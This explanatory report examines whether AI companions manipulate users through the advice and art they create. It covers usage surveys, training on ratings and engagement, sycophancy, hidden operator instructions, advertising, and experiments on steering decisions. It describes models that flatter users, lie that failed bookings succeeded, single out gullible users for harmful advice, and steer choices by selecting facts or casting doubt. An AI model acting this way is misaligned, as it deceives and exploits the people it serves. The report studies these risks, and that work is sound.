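# Manipulation by AI companions that create art and advice for their users

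## AI companions, the content they create, and what manipulation means

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for continuing personal conversation. Replika, Character.ai and Nomi are popular commercial products built for this purpose. Many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT or Gemini in much the same way, returning to them to talk about their lives, and the word "companion" covers both. A companion also creates content for its user, such as advice, stories, songs, images, and letters or messages that they write together. This content is meant for one person and often draws on what the system has stored about that person.

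The art and advice that AI companions create can change what users believe, feel, want and do. Users often want this, since advice that cannot affect a decision is of little use. The worry is about influence that works other than by being good advice, especially when the company behind the companion benefits. Whether such influence is manipulation depends both on how companions work and on what manipulation is, which philosophers have not settled.

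### Who uses companions, and for what

Companion apps are artificial personas that run on large language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text to generate text. According to Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK*, a trade-press report on research by the Autonomy Institute, they often add a human-like avatar, an adjustable personality and long-term memory. In *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) scanned 110 companion platforms and concluded that general-purpose tools, rather than purpose-built apps, still dominated "parasocial" relationships with AI, meaning one-sided bonds like those viewers form with a television presenter.

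The number of people counted as having an AI companion depends heavily on the survey question. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University, classified 27% of adult internet users in the United States as companion users in May 2026. These people used a language model at least occasionally and had turned to it in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including romantic chat, company when lonely and entertainment. In the tables that Rainie and Husser (2026) published with the survey, 66% of these users selected entertainment, 38% advice on personal matters, 20% loneliness and 9% romantic chat. About 45% described AI as just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator, while 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidant.

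A narrower question gives a much smaller number. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 4% of US adults said in February that they use chatbots for companionship, and 10% for emotional support or advice. These results are similar to Elon's. A fifth of Elon's 27% is about 5%, close to Pew's figure for companionship, and 38% of the 27% is about 10%, in line with Pew's figure for support or advice. The comparison is rough because Elon counted internet users, Pew counted all adults, and the questions were worded differently. Still, around one American adult in twenty seems to turn to AI for company and one in ten for personal advice or support, while a larger group chats with it for fun. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports higher shares among adults under 30, at 7% for companionship and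 20% for emotional support or advice.

One result that fits less well is from Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), in which 35% of US adults said they had tried a companion app at least once and 8% called themselves frequent users. The question was simply whether people had ever used "AI companion apps", so some respondents may have been thinking of ChatGPT.

British figures show a similar spread. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, a release from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, draws partly on a survey of 2,081 adults in August and September 2026. Of the adults who use chatbots, 12% had interacted with an AI character, or roughly 8% of all adults. Half of them felt emotionally connected to the character, and 14% sometimes forgot it was not a real person. *When AI Becomes A Friend*, by the lawyer Zena Bolwig (2026), cites a higher figure from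 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute found that 33% of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year, though only 4% did so daily.

Advice is the best documented of the things people ask AI companions to make. Rainie and Husser found that 67% of the companion users in Elon's survey had used AI to explore health or lifestyle questions, 41% financial questions, and 39% questions about their career or education, while 11% had used it for questions about how to vote. Pew found that 24% of US adults use chatbots to create or edit pictures or videos. Stories often take the form of roleplay, in which the user and the system take turns acting out a scene. Ofcom found that 35% of chatbot users aged 13 to 17 had done this. Neither the Elon nor the Pew list of uses includes songs, so they don't show how common those requests are.

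In the Elon survey, reported by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 71% of users agreed that AI gives them good advice. But 35% said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, and 27% said that it at times wants to keep them talking. These answers are users' impressions and do not establish how often the systems behave this way, or why.

### Four things that shape an output

Four things shape the advice or songs a companion produces: the trained model, the operator's instructions, the stored memory of the user, and the user's request.

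The core of the system is the trained model, a very large set of numbers that determine which words are likely to follow a given text. Its developer sets those numbers first by training the model on a large amount of text, and then through further techniques, such as refining the model for specific tasks, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls "post-training". Some post-training uses users' ratings of answers. The finished model is typically the same for every user of a product, so the system can tailor an answer to one person only through the text it feeds into the model.

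Part of that text comes from the operator, the company that runs the service. The operator may be the model's developer or another firm that rents access to the model. It places written instructions, usually called a system prompt, before the user's first message, and the user normally does not see them. These instructions can give the companion a name and a manner, rule out certain subjects, or set the length of answers. By rewriting them, an operator can change the companion's behaviour for every user overnight, without any new training.

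Stored memory is a file of notes or extracts from earlier conversations. When the user comes back, software selects the notes that look relevant and adds them to the model's input. The model itself does not change, so in this sense it has not got to know the user. But the effect for the user can be much the same, because an answer can include a remark they made eight months ago.

The request itself comes last, along with the rest of the current conversation. Users can also add their own standing instructions, and 28% of Elon's companion users had told their chatbot how to treat or respond to them.

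Suppose a man asks his companion for a poem for his father's seventieth birthday. The result looks like a birthday poem because of the model's training. The operator's instructions call for a warm and cheerful manner. The stored notes include the facts that the father keeps bees and that father and son quarrelled in the spring. The poem is affectionate and mentions bees throughout, but it leaves out the quarrel. The operator's call for cheerfulness may have kept it out, the software may never have selected that note, or birthday poems in the training text may rarely mention quarrels. The son cannot tell which from reading the poem, and he could not tell what shaped a sentence of advice by reading it either. For a song or a picture, the language model often writes lyrics or a description, and a second model turns them into sound or an image. The personal details pass to the second model with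 the text.

### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, whether or not the method is fair. A friend who gets you to come to the cinema with her has persuaded you, whether she did it by describing the film or by sulking.

Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and evidence that they can examine and reject. Todd (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Manipulation*, gives the example of a charity worker who asks a passer-by for a donation and points out the moral reasons for helping people in need. Coercion is at the other extreme and works by a threat that the victim cannot reasonably resist. Todd's example is a robber who says "your money or your life". The charity worker and the robber both want some of the passer-by's money, and both act openly, so the passer-by knows what each of them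 is doing.

To deceive someone is to make them believe something false, usually on purpose. In an example Todd borrows from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man at a fork in the road sends travellers bound for Pinsk to Minsk instead, perhaps because he gets a dollar for every car that arrives there. He deceives them, but few people would call it manipulation. According to Rudinow, this is because the man takes advantage of a goal the travellers already have and does not try to change it. Todd finds this explanation insufficient. If the man invented an accident on the Pinsk road and people decided to go to Minsk, his lie would have changed their goal, but they would probably still feel duped rather than manipulated. Todd suspects that the trick is too crude to count as manipulation, since it relies only on people's general readiness to believe directions and not on special knowledge of the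 traveller's situation or psychology. If he is right, an AI companion's stored memory matters a good deal, because it can supply such knowledge.

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), lists familiar forms of manipulation. In its example, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another. After failing to convince her with reasons, he might make her feel guilty about her plan, nag her, play up a fear, threaten to withdraw his friendship, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Guilt-tripping is probably the most common of these, and it doesn't require saying anything false.

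A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone builds into a choice to help people choose better. The term comes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, and the standard example is a cafeteria manager who puts healthier food at eye level. People disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. Defenders point out that something has to be at eye level, and that a surgeon has to describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate, although patients respond differently to the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an example. Passengers on a packed underground train will inevitably bump into one another, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. An AI companion is in the surgeon's position whenever it gives advice, because it has to put some consideration first. By the encyclopedia's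 argument, that alone does not entitle the companion's operator to choose whichever order suits its own interests.

Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion is too broad. Todd gives the example of a man who wears cologne on a date. He hopes to influence the woman he is with, and not by giving her something to reason about, but most people would hesitate to call him manipulative. The definition would include him, and anyone who also held that manipulation is always wrong would have to condemn nearly every influence except argument.

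A workable definition of manipulation is influence that works by impairing or exploiting a person's reasoning, rather than by giving good reasons, and that falls short of coercion. This covers the guilt trip, at least when the guilt is undeserved, and excludes both the charity worker and the robber. It can also apply to a machine whether or not the machine intends anything. Its weak point is the word "exploiting", which leaves room for argument about the surgeon and the cafeteria. Philosophers also dispute the definition as a whole. Some define manipulation as bypassing reason, others define it as trickery or pressure, and some doubt that any single definition will do.

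### Process harm and outcome harm

Influence can cause two kinds of harm, and either can occur without the other. Process harm is the harm of being influenced in a way that undermines one's reasoning, whatever the result. Outcome harm is harm from the belief or action that the influence produces.

A woman who shames her brother about his body until he joins a gym manipulates him by working on his insecurity, even if he gets fitter and is glad of it. By contrast, a financial adviser might set out the case for buying a flat fairly and completely, including the risks. If the client buys and loses her savings when prices collapse, she has suffered an outcome harm, but nobody tampered with her reasoning. Medical ethics treats manipulation as a serious harm in its own right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers in that field hold that it undermines the validity of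 a patient's consent, and this would apply even to an operation that went well.

The two kinds of harm also require different evidence. To find outcome harm, researchers have to follow people after the conversation and compare them with others who did not have it. To find process harm, they have to examine the conversation itself and how the influence worked on the person. A user's satisfaction, like the brother's, is weak evidence about either kind.

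### The case of Mara

Mara is an invented user who has paid for a companion for a year. She talks to it most evenings, and it stores what she tells it about her work, her friends and her worries.

A woman who uses an AI companion gets a job offer in another city. If she accepts, she will have little time left for the companion. She asks it whether to take the job, then asks for a song about the decision, and then for help with her reply to the employer.

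The company that makes the companion also operates it and writes its instructions, which are hidden from Mara. The company earns more the longer she subscribes.

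## How training, instructions and revenue give a system an aim to influence

The company's interest in keeping Mara subscribed can affect her only if it influences the companion's replies. Someone at the company could write it into the hidden instructions. Training the model on what users like, or on how long they keep talking, can also have this influence without anyone intending it. The system then has an aim only in the sense that training has made it more likely to produce replies with a certain effect on people. The result for Mara may be much the same as if someone had planned it.

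### Learning from ratings and engagement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. After initial training on text, the model learns from examples of ideal responses and then through reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with a set of reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model.

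People cannot score millions of responses by hand, so developers usually train a reward model to predict human judgements. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first score minus the second. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training a language model to produce responses that score highly is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

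*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Meta developed the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. The team built 15 versions of the model, with the stated goal of improving engagement. It measured breadth, roughly how regularly people used the characters during a test week, and depth, how much people used them if they used them at all.

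The team could not train on these measures directly. Instead, it paid annotators to rank responses by how engaging they were, and trained reward models on the rankings. It also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a response or give it a thumbs-up. The annotators' preferences supplied the main reward, and the two predictions helped to select examples for further training. The team then gave each new version to a random group of users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

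Images contributed to this. When the characters began to make images on request, breadth rose by 1.7% over a text-only version. The next version could also generate an image unprompted when the model judged that one would enrich the conversation. Breadth rose by a further 2.1%, though that version included other improvements.

These results come from real users, but they don't show why people chatted more. The numbers would rise whether a character had become funnier or harder to leave. The reward models were also imperfect predictors of engagement. The reward model trained on user conversations rated one version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but depth fell by 2.9% when people used that version. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and from then on it treated win rates above 65% as a warning.

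Other developers have trained on users' reactions more directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will give a response a "Love" reaction. Over ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions from live users, and these reactions were associated with users staying longer with the product. The paper recommends combining this score with checks on factuality and safety, because on its own it would mainly reward a positive tone. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a language model to predict from people's histories how they would react to the next item, and uses these predictions in place of live users' reactions. The training data cover 636 million likes, shares, comments and other events by 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language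 platform.

### When the content changes the person who rates it

All of these methods treat a rating as information about the content. But a rating also depends on the person who gives it, and the content may have changed that person.

Let *s* be the user's state, meaning everything about her that affects her ratings, such as her beliefs, mood and habits. The system produces content *a*, and she gives it a rating *r(a, s)*. The content also moves her to a new state, *s′ = f(s, a)*, in which she rates whatever comes next. Suppose that training maximises the sum of her ratings over a series of exchanges. The system can raise the sum by producing content that she rates highly as she is now, or by producing content that changes her into someone who will rate later content highly, and the sum does not distinguish between the two.

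In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a user rates candid advice 7 in each of ten exchanges. She rates content that fosters dependence 6 the first time, because she finds it a little cloying, and 9 the next nine times, because she has come to rely on it. By her original standards, those last nine pieces deserve only 4 each.

| | First exchange | Each of the next nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
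| Candid advice | 7 | 7 | 70 |
| Dependence-fostering content, as she rates it at the time | 6 | 9 | 87 |
| The same content by her original standards | 6 | 4 | 42 |

Training on the total therefore favours the content that fosters dependence, 87 to 70, even though that content is much worse by the user's original standards. This outcome follows from adding up sincere ratings, whether or not anyone wants it.

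Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the general theory in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first exposure and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. From the third exposure on, the total is higher than if the system had left him alone. They also proved that, when a single, irreversible change in how a person rates things is possible, training over a long enough series of interactions will favour causing it if the best average rating the system can achieve is higher after the change than without it.

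Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible training objectives, and none of them solved the problem. Judging the system by the person's original standards throughout can trap the person in those standards. A therapy chatbot trained this way would keep encouraging a client's unhealthy thought patterns if he endorsed them at the start, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A stricter objective permits influence only if the person would prefer the result to having no system at all, according to every set of standards they might come to hold. In cases like Bob's, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing. The mathematics does not settle the moral question of which standards should count when a person's standards change.

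### Why short horizons do not remove the problem

The horizon is the number of exchanges over which training adds up the ratings. In the worked example, candour has a higher total than dependence over one exchange, 7 to 6. Over two exchanges, dependence is ahead by 15 to 14, and the gap widens as the horizon gets longer. An obvious remedy is to train on one exchange at a time, so that the system isn't rewarded for changing the user in ways that raise later ratings.

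This works only if the user's rating reflects her state before the content affected her. In practice she reads first and rates afterwards, so the rating is closer to *r(a, s′)* than to *r(a, s)*. Suppose Mara complains about a colleague, and the companion replies that nobody at her office has ever deserved her. By the time she rates the reply, it may have made her angrier at the colleague and fonder of the companion. If she then gives it a 9, it outscores a candid reply rated 7 within a single exchange. In Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, converting him is the best policy even with a horizon of one if the system counts only his verdict after the exposure. They suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles this arrangement, since annotators judge a response after it could have flattered or impressed them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) addresses a related problem and proposes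 an audit to detect when a shift in the rater's state has biased the data.

Some one-step signals also contain information about the future. One of Meta's signals, whether a user keeps talking within ten minutes, depends on the state the last reply left her in. A model trained to raise that signal one reply at a time therefore still benefits from replies that make it hard to stop. Short-horizon training also cannot undo a change that has already happened. Once a user is dependent, content that feeds her dependence gets its reward of 9 immediately.

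A longer horizon can help when the harm eventually lowers users' ratings. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but later loses the platform the user's trust, so it looks good only over a short horizon. They add that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. If users in the worked example had come to resent the dependence and rated the later content 5, the total for fostering dependence would have been 51, and a ten-exchange horizon would have favoured candour. The right horizon therefore depends on whether people come to dislike or like what was done to them, which a developer may not know in advance.

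### Sycophancy as a product of training

Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It often becomes stronger during preference training, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens.

In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible response by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. *r* is the response's reward, and β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model is equally likely to agree with her or correct her. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting, training makes agreement about 2.7 times as likely as correction when β is 1, and about 7.4 times as likely when β is 2. If correcting earns more, training makes agreement less likely. A model that almost never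 agreed before training changes little, because the probability being multiplied is so small.

Researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual quiz questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected her, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made sycophancy more common on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less common on the rest.

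The reward models thus favoured correction on most questions, and preference training need not make a model more sycophantic in every case. Still, in the team's test, a model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. Quiz questions also have right answers, which a reward model can learn to recognise. The question of whether Mara should take the job has no such answer, so there is less to discourage the model from agreeing.

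The bias starts with the people who rate responses. An earlier study cited by Shapira and colleagues found that annotators tend to prefer responses that match a user's views, even after allowing for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because someone who holds a mistaken belief cannot mark down a response for sharing it. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings on a companion's advice are a particularly bad signal, since the user is rating replies to her own account of her life. They also derived a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. It needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a response agrees through what it emphasizes.

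### What simulated users have shown

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' ratings could produce worse things than flattery. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The conversations were of four kinds:

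- Users with a problem such as drug use talked to a therapy chatbot and liked it when the chatbot endorsed what they wanted to do.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed, which they could not see.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- Users asked political questions that gave away their own views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four cases. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence and drug use. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk people out of the trip. The adviser left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, so more users made those choices. The model agreed with even the most extreme political opinions.

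In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. For the therapy conversations, the team then made only some users exploitable, describing them in the background notes as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sensible advice. When the notes no longer called these users gullible, the model still identified them from other cues. A companion's stored memory could contain many such cues.

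The remedies were disappointing. Mixing in safety data, up to three quarters of the training total, barely changed the behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to spot. The trained models often scored only slightly worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, the difference disappeared.

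The team also had some models write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good, and quite often it openly described deceiving the user as acceptable for that purpose. As Williams and colleagues point out, such reasoning does not reliably reflect how a model arrives at its output, so it does not establish intent.

The experiment involved no real users. The researchers designed the simulated ratings to reward harmful replies, and they call the set-up for the advice on harmful choices unrealistic. Most of the training covered only one or two exchanges. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm did not increase much. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to identify exploitable users and treat them differently, if such users exist and their ratings are used in training, but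 not how many such users a real companion has or whether any company's model has learned to do this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something milder than this happened in a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

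OpenAI's explanation fits the theory fairly well. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI noted that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Because OpenAI's own early assessment blamed a combination of changes, it does not establish how much the ratings contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

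Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but a small group of users who had tried the new version appeared to like it, so the company launched it. If a model pleases people by flattering them, the flattery will improve its results on a test of whether they are pleased.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That is the right correction if people tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But if they come to depend on flattery, as in the worked example, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction will reward flattery even more.

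### Instructions that the user does not see

The emergency change to ChatGPT's system prompt took effect before OpenAI had restored the old model, and OpenAI says the change removed much of the harm. An operator can also use a system prompt to introduce influence. The prompt for Mara's companion might say "Be warm and encouraging", which could bias its advice without anyone intending it. Or the operator might deliberately give it an aim, with an instruction such as "If the user mentions plans that would reduce her use of the app, bring up what she would lose." The song about her decision could then dwell on the friends and streets she would leave behind, and she would have no way of knowing why.

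Developers work hard to make models follow instructions because this also makes them useful. Nie and colleagues report that at Meta, the share of test replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over seven versions. Those instructions were about personality and tone, not about keeping customers. But a model that follows them more faithfully will probably also follow instructions to keep customers more faithfully, unless its developer has trained it to refuse. This evidence is about what the method can do and doesn't establish how many operators give such instructions.

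### Revenue from subscriptions and advertising

A company that depends on subscriptions profits when users renew. This can affect its product even if the company never writes a manipulative instruction or trains on renewals. It can test two versions of a companion on different groups and keep the one that more people go on paying for. If one version does better because it discourages people from leaving, the company may select it without learning why it did better. But users also renew because they get good advice and good songs, and those who feel manipulated can cancel, so the incentive does not always favor manipulation.

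Advertising adds a third party who pays for access to the user. Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* recounts that in 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a last resort. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By 21 October they were running or about to launch in 89 countries, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, though not all stayed. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites an estimate of about 60,000 active advertisers in early October. The ads were then earning revenue at a rate of about $1 billion a year. They appear only on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan.

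Microsoft has shown ads in its Copilot assistant since 2023, according to *Many AI companies will adopt advertising*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Standard. A Microsoft employee quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising Ads In Copilot* says the ads began in 2024. Perplexity has experimented with ads since 2024, and Anthropic says it has no plans for any. AFP writes that Google is considering ads in Gemini, but Search Engine Roundtable notes that Google has twice denied having such plans. Google does show ads in AI Mode, the chat version of its search engine.

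OpenAI says that ads do not affect what ChatGPT tells people. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* explains that a separate language model reads the conversation, summarises it and picks an ad. If the user has agreed to personalised ads, it also draws on earlier conversations. Someone who wants help laying out a CV might see an ad for a design service. The company says that it keeps ads out of conversations about a user's own mental health and does not use ads to make people stay longer. If the company's description of its own system is accurate, a person who uses free ChatGPT as a companion may see ads based on what they have confided, but the advice should be the same as it would be without ads.

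ChatGPT's ads have become harder for users to tell apart from its answers. The first ads came in a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label. According to AdExchanger, the latest ones have no box, and the label sits off to one side. In October OpenAI also announced picture ads that will appear alongside ChatGPT's image generation, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports that they will carry labels and stay separate from the images users create. OpenAI has begun testing agents sponsored by businesses. It also says it is exploring "more native ways" for businesses to reach consumers, in an announcement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026).

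Experiments suggest why the separation matters. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* and reported in HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026), researchers gave 12 AI models medical cases, either alone or with a clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug 48% of the time with the ad and 35% without it, and mentioned the ad in only 30% of their responses. The ads did not lead them to recommend treatments that lacked evidence, so a patient would have had little reason to suspect the answers. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, Tang and Shin (2026) report that many of their participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. The two experiments show that mixing ads into answers would work and that users would find it hard to detect,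 but they don't show that any company on the market does it.

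## How advice can steer a decision

If training or hidden instructions give Mara's companion the aim of keeping her subscribed, its advice about the job offer can serve that aim without any false statements. The companion can leave out facts, frighten her, or tell her what she already wanted to hear. Researchers have tested several of these methods on thousands of people. In most of the experiments, they gave a language model a goal and measured how far people's beliefs and choices moved towards it.

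### Ways of steering

The simplest way to steer a decision is to choose which facts to mention. Every adviser has to choose, because no reply can include every relevant fact. But an adviser steers the user when it leaves out facts that count against the option it favours. Even if the user checks every sentence of such advice, they may find them all true.

A companion can frame the same fact to make it more or less attractive. If Mara stays where she is, it can accurately say that she is "keeping the life she has built" or "turning down a better job". It can also treat one option as the default, so that only the other seems to need a justification.

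Other methods work on the user's emotions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines an appeal to fear as exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones, so a proportionate warning does not count. An appeal to guilt makes people feel that they have acted badly, or that they would if they failed to act. False urgency presses them to decide by stressing a deadline or a shortage. Mara's companion might gain more by encouraging her to delay, because the offer will lapse if she doesn't reply.

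A companion can also cast doubt on the user's judgement or memory, or on the people and institutions she would otherwise consult, which gives her more reason to rely on the companion. Telling the user that she is right also steers her when she is undecided and needs to hear an objection. If Mara is keen on the new job, a companion that validates her will help persuade her to leave her current one. Training on users' ratings tends to encourage this validation, whether or not it serves the operator.

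Suppose the new job pays more, but rents in the new city are higher. Mara has told the companion that she is bored at work and dreads having to make new friends. The table shows a candid reply and three that steer her towards staying.

| | What the companion might write | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Candid advice | "Higher rent will take part of the raise. You've been bored at work for months, which is a reason to go. You also dread having to make new friends, and that would be hard at first. Could you ask for another week and spend a weekend there?" | Gives reasons on both sides and a way to find out more |
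| Selecting facts | "Higher rent will take part of the raise, and you've told me how much you dread having to make new friends. Everyone you know is here." | Leaves out her boredom at work |
| Casting doubt on her judgement | "You tend to make big decisions when you're tired, and then you regret them. Are you sure you really want this?" | Makes her less willing to trust herself |
| Validating | "You said you can't face the upheaval. That makes complete sense, and you don't owe anyone an explanation." | Endorses a reluctance that she has not yet examined |

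The reply that casts doubt is the only one that clearly matches any of the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues looked for. The cues are appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency, doubt about one's own perception, doubt about one's surroundings, false promises, pressure to conform, and "othering", which means disparaging or unfairly blaming another group. They don't include selecting facts, framing, or validation. A companion could therefore steer Mara effectively and still score well on a test that counts these cues.

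### The Google DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative cues, and efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after contact with it. They used propensity as a stand-in for process harm and efficacy as a stand-in for outcome harm.

They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). The model was Google's own Gemini 3 Pro. Within each experiment, chance decided which of three groups a participant joined:

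- **Explicit steering.** The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had a hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **Information cards.** Participants turned over cards with written arguments that favoured one side, and did not talk to an AI model.

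Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, read the cards or exchanged at least five messages with the model, and then rated their view again. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the goal moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They counted it as flipped if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

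Participants then faced two tests of behaviour, one involving money. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary 1,000 pounds or dollars (or a sum in rupees) between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a professional adviser and stake a small real bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements, and could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

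The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. In finance, 316 people under explicit steering strengthened their belief and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. With the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. The odds ratio, calculated from the unrounded odds, is 4.76. Under explicit steering, 49% of people strengthened their belief, compared with 17% with the cards.

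The table lists every comparison with the cards. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with the model. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

| Subject and outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Policy: flipped belief | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
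| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Policy: donated | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
| Finance: flipped belief | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance: staked money | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
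| Health: strengthened belief | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Health: flipped belief | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health: asked to consult an adviser | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The model changed beliefs about policy and finance more than the cards did. Its effects on behaviour were smaller and less consistent. It got more people to sign petitions, but the increase in donations could be due to chance. In finance, 62% of people staked money after explicit steering and 60% after non-explicit steering, compared with 52% after reading the cards.

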